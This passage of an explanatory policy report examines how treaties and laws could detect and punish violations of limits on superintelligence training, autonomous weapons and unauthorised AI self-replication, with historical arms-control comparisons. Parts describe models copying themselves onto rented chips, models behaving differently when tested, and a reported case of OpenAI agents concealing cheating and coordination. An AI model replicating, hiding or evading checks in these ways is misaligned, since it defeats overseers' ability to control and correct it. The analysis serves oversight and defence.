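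The draft partly makes up for this by relying on the two countries' intelligence services and on whistleblowers. It would cancel any confidentiality agreement that stopped someone from reporting a violation and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Scher and colleagues believe governments could locate the largest data centres in "days or weeks", and probably those with around 10,000 H100s too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect serious difficulty below 100, although their limit is 16.

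Verification would involve a considerable loss of secrecy. The agreement's technical body would pass everything it learned to both Washington and Beijing. Inspectors would promise confidentiality, but an American company would still have to accept that Chinese officials could examine the code for its next model, and Chinese companies would have to accept the same from American officials. Military data centres could have different checks that gave foreigners less access, which would make the agreement easier to accept but would also make those sites the obvious place to cheat.

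### Checking a ban on AI-led research

Officials would check the draft agreement's limits on research by interviewing AI researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in organisations whose work is close to the forbidden subjects. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make such monitoring plausible. They concede that a small group working on a different kind of AI with ordinary computers might escape notice.

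It is harder to check whether AI is doing AI research. A model that designs a better training method may run on the same chips as one that fixes a shop's website, so inspectors would have to look at what people ask models to do and what the models produce. AI companies already scan requests for signs of weapons work, but nobody knows whether such scanning catches everything. Letting foreign inspectors do it would also expose customers' private data.

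Scher and colleagues could largely set this problem aside in 2025 because existing models did not seem capable of advancing AI research much. That is no longer true at Anthropic, where Claude now leads some of the research. Company records could show who approved each experiment, but a company that wanted to cheat would control those records. Evidence would therefore most likely come from an employee.

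### The same drone with different software

Arms inspectors cannot tell by looking at a drone whether a person must approve its attacks, because the same drone may follow a pilot's commands or choose targets by itself, depending on its software. In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) therefore considers it virtually impossible to confirm in advance that an armed drone cannot attack autonomously. Even if inspectors read the software and found nothing wrong, the drone's owner could install another version after they left.

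Armies are unlikely to let inspectors read a weapon's software. Gubrud (2014) reports in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that sceptics at an early UN meeting argued that governments would never allow such intrusive inspections and that even clearly written software can be hard to interpret. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC, 2018) accepts the objection and concludes that a treaty should verify each attack instead of the weapon.

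Altmann, a physicist who developed this idea with Mark Gubrud, would use sealed records:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls and every command. The weapon separately records when it fired.
2. Software turns each record into a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the record. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash.
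3. The station sends its hash to the weapon, which stores it as proof that the two were in contact.
4. A treaty organisation collects the hashes but leaves the records with the army.
5. Some months later, and usually within about a year, the organisation asks for the records of certain attacks and checks that they produce the same hashes.

The organisation could choose which attacks to check at random or because something looked suspicious, such as a reaction too fast for a human. The delay keeps useful information from the enemy. Keeping the records would add little work because armies already record most remote attacks. Uppsala University (2026) argues that verification has required mutual trust at moments when both sides felt vulnerable, and that such a moment has passed. Sealed records partly answer this objection because they would require less trust than open access to software, although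 governments would still have to agree to keep them.

The method has several gaps. Random checks of recorded attacks cannot find an attack that an army never recorded, so investigators would need other evidence of it, such as wreckage or witnesses. The records would also show that an operator pressed a button, but not whether the operator had thought about the decision. A drone that loses its link to the pilot cannot receive the final hash, even though the UN experts' text would allow it to finish an attack on a target the pilot had chosen. The system would have to seal the pilot's choice of target before the link failed. Altmann proposes a separate procedure for weapons that destroy themselves in the attack, and says researchers still need to study how armies might cheat.

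The records needed would also depend on the rule being enforced. Altmann designed his for a treaty that requires human control of every attack. To check compliance with the Red Cross's proposed ban on targeting people, an investigator would need records that include the target profile loaded into the weapon. The experts' prohibitions mostly repeat existing law, so an investigator would still have to judge whether the attack was lawful.

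The weapons reviews that Additional Protocol I requires happen earlier but reveal less. Reviewers judge whether a weapon is legal and may also decide that it needs particular training or rules for its use, according to *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020). The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) points out that armies carry out these reviews when they buy equipment, which is also when they specify how people and machines will work together. A good review can thus prevent a violation, but it cannot prove to other countries that none occurred, because they seldom see the results and a later software update could make the findings out of date.

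That leaves investigation after an attack. In *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, Kallenborn (2025) suggests examining drones that have crashed or been shot down. Their logs and video may show how they chose a target. A drone that had no means of receiving commands almost certainly acted autonomously. If hundreds of drones react together to events, they probably don't each have a pilot, although drones following a fixed route can look similar.

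Kallenborn also says that the absence of a special AI chip would be strong evidence that a drone was not autonomous. This evidence would be weaker under the UN experts' definition, which does not require AI. Military drones may also encrypt their data or destroy themselves. The best-known case remains disputed. A UN report in 2021 alleged that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had hunted retreating soldiers in Libya, but the head of Türkiye's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used the drone that way.

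Investigators can probably expose an army that uses illegal weapons on a large scale, because it will lose many of them and investigators will be able to recover some. A single attack is much easier to deny. Neither investigations nor sealed records would reveal a stockpile that an army has never used, so a ban on possession would depend mainly on insiders and intelligence.

### Finding a copy that runs on one chip

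Counting chips does little to detect self-replication. A model only has to run, not train, to copy itself, and the smaller Qwen models in Palisade's experiments each ran on a single rented chip. Even 100 such copies would need only about as much power as the container-sized cluster that satellites cannot identify. Most of Baker and colleagues' plan does not cover activity on this scale.

The best chance to detect a self-replicating model is before release, when the developer can test whether it can copy itself and whether it tries to do so without permission. Outsiders then need to confirm that the tested model is the one customers use. Scher and Thiergart suggest doing this with confidential computing, which would not reveal the model's weights. This would not help with models that behave differently when tested, or with versions that users modify later.

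After releasing a model, a developer that keeps the weights private can watch for large transfers out of its data centres. Scher and Thiergart see promise in combining strong security around the weights with close monitoring of the data centre to keep track of every running copy. Neither measure works once anyone can download the model.

At that point, cloud providers are best placed to notice. They can see a customer open many accounts, rent chips in several countries or move the same huge file between them. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would make providers check who their customers are. Such checks might stop some agents, as a strict identity check did in UK AISI's tests. They would not stop a criminal who rented the first machine under a real name, or a model that broke into someone else's computers.

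Many ordinary customers also copy models between machines, so a provider would usually need a complaint or a known pattern to tell that something was wrong. Incident reports could supply both. If one company finds an unauthorised copy and quickly shares the details, others can look for the same files or network addresses. But a company can report only what it notices, and by then the model may have made many more copies. The EU requires providers of the largest models to report serious incidents, but the victim of a self-copying agent may have no connection with them.

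### What would give each violation away?

The times in the table are rough estimates. They assume that governments have agreed to the checks described above, which none has yet done.

| Limit | Observable sign | Likely detection time | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training run of 10^26 operations | Cooling equipment, 40 megawatts of power, missing chips | Days or weeks to find a single large site, longer to prove what it is doing | Slower runs, scattered sites and deliberate concealment |
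| No training run above 10^24 operations | Gaps in chip records, reports from insiders | Months, or never if the site is hidden | About 290 chips are enough, too few for satellites to find |
| No AI-led AI research | Records of experiments, reports from staff | Months, probably through a whistleblower | Forbidden and ordinary work use the same models and chips |
| No attacks by prohibited autonomous weapons | Sealed attack records, wreckage, reactions too fast for a human | Days to months from wreckage, up to about a year from records | Unrecorded attacks and weapons that destroy themselves |
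| No unauthorised self-replication | Test results, unusual transfers or rentals, incident reports | Before release in a good test, otherwise days or weeks after the first copy | Models that anyone can download, modify and run on one chip |

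## What could be done to a violator?

A government can fine, close down or imprison violators on its own territory. It can also withhold chips from another state, impose sanctions on it or, at the extreme, sabotage its project. Measures against other states work best when those states are weak, and the countries closest to superintelligence are the strongest. Penalties after the fact could help enforce a ban on autonomous weapons but would do much less for a ban on superintelligence, because whoever built it might be impossible to punish. Governments would have to stop the work on superintelligence before anyone finished it.

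### Companies and the people who run them

The US superintelligence bill would punish violators with prison, forced dissolution and seizure of assets. In their summary of 3 September, Sanders and Casar proposed up to 20 years in prison for individuals, similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which the news site MeriTalk defines as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. According to Tom's Guide, the bill they later introduced reserves prison for certain company decision-makers and for people outside a company who recklessly break the law, which would seem to spare most employees. The government could also seize assets and intellectual property associated with a violation.

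The most useful penalty is probably a milder one, the loss of a licence, which in this bill is the company's charter. An official can withdraw a charter faster than a prosecutor can win a trial, and can restore it if the suspicion was wrong. Dissolving a company can't be reversed in this way. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after an American jury convicted it in 2002, and when the Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, almost nothing was left of the firm. A government might also hesitate to dissolve a company whose models run in hospitals and banks, and the company, knowing this, would be less deterred by the threat.

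Fines suit smaller breaches, such as a late incident report. LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, a bill tracker's page on the 2025 Senate bill, lists a minimum fine of $1 million a day. A model that earns $500 million a year, the lower limit in the AI Kill Switch Act, earns about $1.4 million a day, so its owner could pay the minimum fine and still have revenue left, though perhaps no profit.

Seizing a model is harder than seizing a factory, because the owner may have kept a copy of the weights. A department that took over a superintelligent system as forfeited property would also possess what the law forbids. Under the sponsors' summary, the department would therefore supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Dissolving the company would not by itself ensure that the system was destroyed, since creditors would normally want to sell the company's most valuable assets.

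### Which penalties work across borders?

| Penalty | Company at home | Foreign company that sells there | Foreign company with no business there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prison | Yes | If the suspect travels or another country extradites | The same |
| Fine | Yes | Yes, but the company may leave instead of paying | Hardly ever |
| Loss of licence | Yes | Yes, it closes the market | No effect |
| Dissolution | Yes | Local subsidiary only | No |
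| Seizure of chips and models | Yes, except for copies abroad | Local property only | No |

Extradition usually requires the act to be a crime in both countries, and some countries, including China and Russia, do not hand over their own citizens. A researcher who moved from California to a country without a ban could probably continue there without being extradited. Closing a market to a foreign company puts more pressure on it, especially if the market is as large as the EU's, but this has no effect on a military laboratory that sells nothing.

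To close these gaps, the draft superintelligence agreement by Scher and colleagues would require every member country to punish forbidden research under its own law. If a company in one country hired an engineer in a second to operate chips in a third, each country would have to stop its part of the project. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might even treat the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. They also mention a gentler precedent, an international centre that from 1994 gave former Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills. A ban on AI research would put thousands of well-paid people out of a job, and paying some of them to do something else might prevent more violations than the threat of prison.

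### How large would a penalty have to be?

A penalty deters a violator who weighs costs and benefits if

chance of detection × penalty > gain.

Suppose a violation is worth 100 to a company and the chance of detection is 30 percent. To deter it, the penalty must exceed 100 / 0.3, or about 333. That threshold falls to about 111 if the chance of detection is 90 percent and rises to 2,000 if it is 5 percent. These figures assume that detection always leads to punishment. If half of the detected violators escape on appeal or through political friends, the chance of punishment falls from 30 percent to 15 and the threshold doubles to about 667.

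The formula also assumes that a violator who is caught keeps the gain. If the government takes it away, the violator keeps the gain only in the 70 percent of cases that go undetected. The penalty that must be exceeded to deter the violation then falls to 0.7 × 100 / 0.3, or about 233.

However, a company cannot lose more than it is worth, which limits how much any penalty can deter it. If the chance of detection is 30 percent, even the threat of dissolution deters a company only if it is worth more than 3.3 times what it hopes to gain. That threat may restrain an established, profitable company, but it would barely restrain a start-up that has only a promising idea and rented chips.

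The threat of punishment suits bans on autonomous weapons fairly well. One illegal attack seldom wins a war, and an army that expects to fight for years has to consider later consequences, such as lost arms deliveries or the trial of a commander for war crimes. But the chance of punishment is low for the countries that matter most. The United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Türkiye have not joined the International Criminal Court. The court can try their soldiers for crimes committed in a member country, such as Ukraine, but only after someone arrests them.

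For superintelligence, both sides of the formula fail. If a government believes that success would bring lasting dominance over its rivals, the gain exceeds any penalty those rivals could impose. Success would also reduce the chance of punishment, because other countries could not impose sanctions on a state with overwhelming military and economic power. And if the system escaped control and killed or disempowered humanity, no court would remain to punish the developer. A developer who believes in that danger and goes ahead anyway has already accepted a risk much worse than prison, while one who does not believe in it will consider only the gain and the chance of getting caught.

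Enforcement therefore has to stop a violation before it is complete. Interrupting a forbidden training run works even against someone no threat would deter, but governments would have to succeed nearly every time. If they had a 90 percent chance of stopping each attempt, and ten groups tried independently, the chance that at least one group succeeded would be 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent. Ordinary penalties are still worthwhile because they reduce the number of attempts.

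### Withholding chips

Chip controls can prevent a violation because a developer without enough chips cannot start a large training run. The United States has restricted sales of the best AI chips to China since 2022, and it claims authority over many chips produced abroad because making them depends on American technology. Chinese companies have avoided the restrictions by renting Nvidia chips in other countries' data centres instead of importing them.

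A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses these rentals by requiring licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

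Officials in Washington can now influence what a data centre in Southeast Asia rents to a customer in Beijing, but the gap this rule addresses stayed open for more than four years after the first controls. A determined buyer can still get smuggled chips, hide behind a front company, or use several suppliers that each provide too little to count as significant. China also has chips that it bought earlier and chips that it makes itself. Even Moonshot's estimate is only of a delay, which could be valuable under a ban if inspectors used the time to find the project.

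These controls are also weak as a penalty because China has not violated any AI treaty. The United States imposed them to protect its lead, and a country that loses access to chips whatever it does has no reason to comply with a ban. To enforce a ban with chip controls, governments would have to supply chips only to countries that comply. The draft agreement does this by letting only members own or make AI chips that might be used to build superintelligence, and only under supervision. congress.wiki's *artificial intelligence data center moratorium act* describes a similar idea in S. 4214, which Sanders introduced in March 2026. The bill would restrict exports of key AI hardware to countries without comparable safety laws, so the United States would have to pass such laws before it could fairly demand them of others.

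No country seems likely to cut off the supplies the United States needs for AI. In theory, Taiwan could withhold finished chips, South Korea memory and the Netherlands lithography machines, but all three depend on American military protection. China is freer to act and refines most of the world's rare earths, which many electronic components need, but withholding them would harm far more than AI.

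### Sanctions and the Security Council

Sanctions such as asset freezes, travel bans on officials and trade restrictions cost less than a military response and are easier to reverse. They do the most damage to small economies that depend on trade. But banned goods often still get through. Since 2022, investigators have repeatedly found Western electronics in Russian drones despite export bans, because the parts are cheap, have many civilian uses and pass through traders in third countries. A ban on autonomous weapons would face the same problem, because forbidden drones use largely the same sensors and processors as legal drones and cars. Far fewer companies make advanced AI chips, so cutting off a country's supply is more likely to work.

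The UN Security Council can impose sanctions that bind all countries and can authorise force, but the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain can each veto its decisions. The United States and China are the two countries most likely to build superintelligence first, and Russia is one of the main opponents of binding rules on autonomous weapons. The Council could therefore act only against a violator that none of the five wanted to protect.

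A great power that broke an agreement would mainly lose its reputation. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes an agreement between China and the NATO countries in which no country can switch off another's AI hardware. In that case, countries would comply mainly to protect their reputations, and material penalties would matter little. Finke adds that reputation is worth more if countries with advanced AI continue to gain from trade with those that lack it, which is uncertain. A government that expected superintelligence to make it self-sufficient would worry less about losing its trading partners' trust.

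### From a complaint to an air strike

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues has an unusually detailed enforcement procedure:

1. A member that suspects another sends it a notice, with copies to the agreement's director-general and Executive Council. The other must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten.
2. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the complaining member can ask the council to investigate, including by inspection.
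3. If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring or the surrender of AI hardware. It can also call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions".
4. Protective Actions include sabotage by hacking, seizure of chip clusters and military attacks on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, members should first try trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council.

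A member could take Protective Actions without the council's recommendation if it had credible evidence that anyone, inside or outside the agreement, was building superintelligence or about to start. The action would have to be necessary and proportionate. The attacker would have to publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it would stop. It could not annex territory or change a regime, and it would have to limit civilian harm "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". In return, other members would agree not to retaliate or treat the attack as aggression.

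This power is broader than it looks because one of the agreement's definitions presumes that any unauthorised AI development above its limits aims at superintelligence. Secretly training a model with as much computation as DeepSeek-R1 would therefore count as a project that members may attack. The requirement of proportionality should rule out bombing a data centre over such a model, but the attacker would make the initial judgement of what is proportionate.

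The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards, but the United States and China could each veto a finding that they had violated the agreement or that their own air strike was unjustified. The procedure is therefore much better suited to the two countries acting together against a third than to either restraining the other.

International law is another obstacle. The draft bases Protective Actions on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers accept that a state may strike first when an attack is imminent, but a training run that might produce a dangerous system in a year is far from an imminent attack. Members could promise not to complain about attacks on one another, but the Charter overrides any treaty that conflicts with it. A country outside the agreement keeps its full right to defend itself.

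Scher and colleagues reply that states already take such actions, and cite Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges in 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025. They prefer written conditions to an unspoken threat. That is a reasonable argument for the limits and the public statement, but the promise not to retaliate seems less realistic, especially if the target has nuclear weapons.

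### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists think the threat of sabotage could work without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They argue that any great power would stop a rival from gaining permanent dominance through AI if it could. It would first spy on the rival's project and then secretly disrupt it, for instance by corrupting a training run. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centre's computers or power supply, and finally bomb the site. Because each side knows the other could do this, neither has much to gain from rushing to build superintelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe the leading AI powers are already in this position.

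Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states threaten to make a project fail before it brings any gain, rather than threatening terrible punishment after an attack, as in nuclear deterrence. MAIM therefore doesn't depend on finding a penalty larger than the gain. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to make the steps of escalation clear to one another and to build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

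Critics doubt that anyone would know when to act, because AI research speeds up gradually rather than happening at one moment like a missile launch. The clearest warning sign in the proposal is a project in which AI runs the research by itself and each generation builds the next. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who worked on the draft agreement, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that deterrence needs earlier and more visible red lines. A recent example supports this criticism. Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, and it is unclear whether MAIM would have called for a Chinese response, or what kind.

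A related objection, from Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), is that a government could miss a dangerous project, which might be fatal, or mistake a harmless project for a dangerous one, which might start a war. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND also question the comparison with nuclear deterrence in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Secret sabotage is less likely than bombing to start a war, but it is a poor warning because the victim may think an equipment fault caused the damage.

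An AI project may also be hard to destroy. A company can keep copies of a model's weights in several places, so bombing one data centre delays the project without ending it. The threat of sabotage under MAIM would also give governments a strong reason to scatter and bury their data centres. That would make any later agreement harder to verify, because proposals for inspection depend on large, visible sites.

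A vague threat can still deter. Nuclear powers have long avoided saying exactly what would make them fire, and their rivals have still been careful. MAIM may well be an accurate prediction of what a frightened government would do in a crisis. As a policy, though, it is much riskier than chip controls or inspections, and it would be safest between countries that had already agreed which projects to prohibit.

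### Leaving instead of cheating

A country that no longer wants to keep an agreement can break it secretly or withdraw from it openly. Withdrawal is usually better for everyone else because it gives them warning. The terms of exit therefore affect how many countries cheat. Finke warns that a country is more likely to violate an agreement that leaves it too little sovereignty, particularly if its view of AI's risks and benefits changes quickly.

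| | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible extension of two |
| Reason for leaving | Extraordinary events that threaten a country's supreme interests | Extraordinary events |
| Notice | 12 months | 4 months |
| Before leaving | Remove or disable all large chip clusters and chip-making equipment | No special duty |
| After leaving | Other members may still take Protective Actions | Left open |

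Finke proposes four months because a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, might obtain enough chips for a leading training run and start building a data centre. The fastest construction of a leading site so far took about four months, so members would need to be free of the agreement by then to stay ahead. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. Roughly seven in ten of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study by Koremenos and Nau had longer periods than Finke proposes.

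Finke acknowledges that the fixed term also has a drawback. Developers who expected the limits to lapse could spend the fifth year preparing to resume at full speed. To avoid this, a new organisation would use the five years to propose conditions for relaxing the limits, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and damage to society. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement or let it end.

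Scher and colleagues want leaving to bring no advantage. Their terms fit that aim, because a country that gave up its chips could not race anyone. But a government that withdraws to build more powerful AI is unlikely to ship its chips abroad under Chinese or American supervision. It would more likely stop cooperating the day it gave notice, or give no notice at all. Finke's terms are easier to obey but offer less protection, since the remaining members would have only four months to respond.

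Hardware controls could stop a project without an air strike, and without first proving bad intentions. Scher and colleagues describe three options that they left out of their draft. The United States and China could each install switches in the other's chip clusters that could permanently disable the chips. New chips could stop working unless several countries kept renewing their licences. Or governments could place the most important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate them if the owner withdrew. Each option would also give rivals power over hospitals, banks and factories that depended on the same chips, so governments would probably accept such switches only on hardware they used for training.

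Destroying the chips would give the longest warning. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild the necessary industry. They decided against destroying the chips because people would lose the benefits of existing AI.

### When the violator is a program

No penalty can deter a model that is copying itself from one computer to another. A court can punish whoever released it, if anyone did, but the copies would keep running. Stopping them is like controlling an epidemic, in that the spread dies out if each copy produces, on average, fewer than one further copy before someone removes it.

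If each copy makes one new copy a day and survives for ten days, the median time companies take to notice an intruder, it leaves ten copies behind. To stop the spread, defenders would have to find copies within a day, block more than nine in ten copying attempts, or combine the two, such as by finding copies within three days and blocking 70 percent of attempts. Copying was much faster in Palisade's experiment, but a real outbreak would run short of suitable computers.

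Different people would have to act against different copies. The times below are rough estimates.

| Who acts | Against what | With what authority | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Agents that use its model over the internet | Its terms of service | Minutes, once it knows which accounts |
| Cloud provider | Copies on rented chips | Its contract with the customer | Minutes to hours after a warning |
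| Owner of a hijacked computer | The copy on that machine | Ownership | Hours if the owner has noticed, otherwise weeks |
| Police at home | Copies whose owners do not respond | A court warrant | Days |
| Police abroad | Copies in their country | Their own law, after a request for help | Hours to months |

The developer and the cloud providers could do most in the first hours, and they need no new law to close an account. Police have some experience removing software from machines outside those companies' control. In April 2021 a court allowed the FBI to delete hackers' software from hundreds of American computers without asking each owner first. Earlier that year, police from eight countries took over the servers that controlled Emotet, a network of infected computers, and later used them to remove the program. That operation required long preparation, and it worked because the infected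 machines received instructions from central servers, which independent copies of a model would not have.

Most shutdown powers now before legislators apply to developers. The new department in the Sanders bill could order dangerous systems taken offline or disabled, according to Tom's Guide, but an American order would not bind a server owner in Finland or India. Governments could agree in advance to each designate one agency that is on duty around the clock and can order local cloud providers to isolate particular machines for a few days. The agency would then have to justify the order to a court. Governments could build on the 24-hour contacts that countries already keep for urgent cybercrime requests under the Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty.

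Such an agency would need good evidence, because a rogue copy's files may be identical to legal ones. Thousands of people have downloaded Qwen models for ordinary work, and an order to delete every matching file would affect all of them. Responders would have to check how the model got onto a machine and what it was doing there. They should also expect a rogue copy to hide. In the July attack on Hugging Face, more than a thousand OpenAI agents tried to conceal their cheating and coordination, according to Axios. MeriTalk reports that OpenAI only later acknowledged that the agents had accessed four other services. If the first list of affected machines leaves out even one, a system that copies itself could start spreading again from there.

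## Have earlier bans on dangerous technology held?

Most of the well-known bans on dangerous technology have restrained most countries, but some countries have seriously violated or withdrawn from several of them. Bans have lasted best when few countries badly wanted what was banned. That is bad news for limits on autonomous weapons and superintelligence, although a limit on superintelligence would be easier to enforce in some ways, because few companies could build it and the largest training runs are hard to hide.

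Whether a ban has held depends on the standard. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, compare attempts at arms control since antiquity and count one as successful if it restrains what states do, even if some of them cheat. This standard is sensible for most weapons but too lenient for a technology that might cause an irreversible catastrophe the first time anyone breaks the rule.

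| What governments or scientists banned | How others check | Who broke or left the ban | What happened then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons (1972) | No inspections | Soviet Union, in secret | Admission in 1992, but military laboratories stayed closed |
| Chemical weapons (1993) | Inspections | Syria, among others | Air strikes and loss of voting rights |
| The spread of nuclear weapons (1968) | Inspections | North Korea left in 2003 | Sanctions, but it kept its bombs |
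| Blinding lasers (1995) | No inspections | Nobody known | Armies did without them |
| Antipersonnel mines (1997) | Members' own reports | Five European states left, and Ukraine uses mines | Criticism |
| Some genetic experiments (1974) | No inspections | Nobody known | Safety rules replaced most of the ban |
| Chemicals that destroy ozone (1987) | Members' own reports, air measurements | Illegal producers, notably in China | A crackdown, after which emissions fell |
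| Large missile defences (1972) | Satellites | Soviet Union built an illegal radar, United States left in 2002 | Soviet Union gave up the radar, Russia later abandoned another treaty |

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention forbids its members to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or transfer biological weapons. Britain's draft would also have banned research and included on-site checks, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions, as Leitenberg recounts in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). A member that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

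Soviet leaders approved a massive expansion of their biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before they signed the Biological Weapons Convention. The programme grew to between 40 and 50 research, development and production facilities, many of them nominally civilian. Some were on standby to start making thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. In 1979 an anthrax leak in the city of Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments got their best evidence ten years later, when the director of one of the main facilities defected to Britain.

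American and British officials then pressed Moscow up to fifteen times in just over a year. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme and denied it. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted it in 1992 under American pressure and agreed to open the military laboratories, but the talks on access collapsed in 1996. Leitenberg wrote that three of the laboratories were still closed in 2014. American and European aid to convert the civilian facilities achieved more than pressure did, because it also gave outsiders access to them.

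The lack of inspections also made false suspicions harder to dispel. After the United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, a double agent working for American intelligence kept telling the Soviets that a secret programme continued. Leitenberg doubts that this influenced the Soviet decision to cheat, but Soviet leaders had no inspectors who could have told them the claim was false.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) treats the Biological Weapons Convention as a warning that an agreement on military AI may add little security without credible verification. The warning is fair, because for about two decades the convention did not restrain the government with the largest programme. It has still been of some use, since it has 189 parties, none has withdrawn, and no government openly claims a right to biological weapons.

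### Bans with inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a permanent inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, and 193 parties, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. Inspectors confirmed that members had destroyed every stockpile they declared, about 72,000 tonnes. The United States destroyed the last of it in 2023.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 to avoid American air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. It had not declared everything, and its forces used sarin again in 2017. Russia protected Syria in the Security Council. The United States bombed Syrian targets in 2017 and again, with Britain and France, in 2018. The convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. Bashar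 al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and experts are still working out how to eliminate the rest of Syria's chemical weapons programme, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *International experts convene in London to tackle evolving chemical weapons threats*. The ministry also accuses Russia of continuing to use chemical weapons, which Russia denies.

Inspectors destroyed most of Syria's chemical arsenal but could not find what Syria had hidden. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory, much as the draft superintelligence agreement would. No member demanded one in the convention's first 25 years.

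The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows only five countries to have nuclear weapons. Its other members promise not to acquire them and accept inspections, and in return they get access to civilian nuclear power. Governments accepted these inspections largely because they feared nuclear war. Finke notes that President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to one at one in three or higher. Such checks are rare outside the nuclear field. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts only two other major arms agreements since the Second World War that require verification: the Chemical Weapons Convention and a treaty on conventional forces in Europe that has since collapsed.

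In 1992 inspectors' samples suggested that North Korea had made more plutonium than it declared. The country announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next year, reversed it before the notice period ended, and finally left in 2003. It tested a bomb in 2006. Many governments do not recognise the withdrawal, and the UN has imposed heavy sanctions, but North Korea has kept its weapons. Detection worked reasonably well, but other governments had no acceptable way to stop a state willing to be poor and isolated.

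India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty and also have nuclear weapons, which brings the number of nuclear powers to nine. In the 1960s many people expected 25 to 30 nuclear powers within a few decades. Scharre and Lamberth consider the lower number a tremendous success and attribute it partly to the difficulty of building a bomb.

### Blinding lasers and landmines

Campaigners against autonomous weapons often cite a 1995 CCW protocol because it banned a weapon before any army had used it widely. The protocol forbids lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. It provides for no inspections, and many armies could build such lasers, but Scharre and Lamberth found in 2022 that none had fielded them.

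The ban on lasers designed to cause permanent blindness seems to work because it is narrow. Armies may still use "dazzlers", lasers that blind an enemy temporarily and often serve the same purpose. The rule also depends on what a weapon is designed to do, not on a technical measure such as beam power, so progress in laser technology has not made it obsolete. The protocol shows that governments can ban a weapon in advance, but in this case their armies had to give up very little.

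The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty went further, banning its members from using, making, stockpiling or transferring antipersonnel mines. Members report on their own stockpiles, and campaigners publish a yearly survey of compliance. The United States, Russia and China never joined. Even so, members have destroyed more than 55 million mines, and 157 of the 162 members report that they have none left, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026).

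In 2025 and early 2026 the Mine Ban Treaty lost members for the first time. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left because of the threat from Russia, as Abramson reports in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026). They gave the required six months' notice. Countries cannot withdraw during a war, so Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty instead, which is not allowed either. Ukraine has since produced and used new mines, dropping some from drones.

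The remaining members expressed "regret" at the withdrawals and told Ukraine that its obligations still applied. New Zealand, speaking for four Latin American countries, complained that this was too weak. Poland now wants almost 15 million mines, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026), and Finland wants one million. *Finland's Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push* (Zaghloul, 2026) contrasts Finland's purchase with its calls for international control of AI.

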